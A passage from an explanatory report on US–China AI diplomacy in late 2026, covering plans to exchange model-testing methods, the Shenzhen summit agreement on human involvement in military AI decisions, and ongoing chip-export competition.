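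Before the next summit, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). This would be the closest thing yet to a shared study of the danger, because each government would see how the other tests for it. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November.

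Xi said there that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remained under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This appears to extend Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement reduces the danger that a machine starts a war, but doesn't limit what either country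 may build.

The press reported no separate session of the AI dialogue at the summit, so it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place in any other form. Neither Bessent nor Xi credited the international assessments in their reported remarks. The summer's break-ins more likely prompted the incident channel, since they showed both governments a problem that could cross their borders by accident.

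Competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, which may also make it harder for Trump to keep promises to Xi, according to analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and would not be affected by it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
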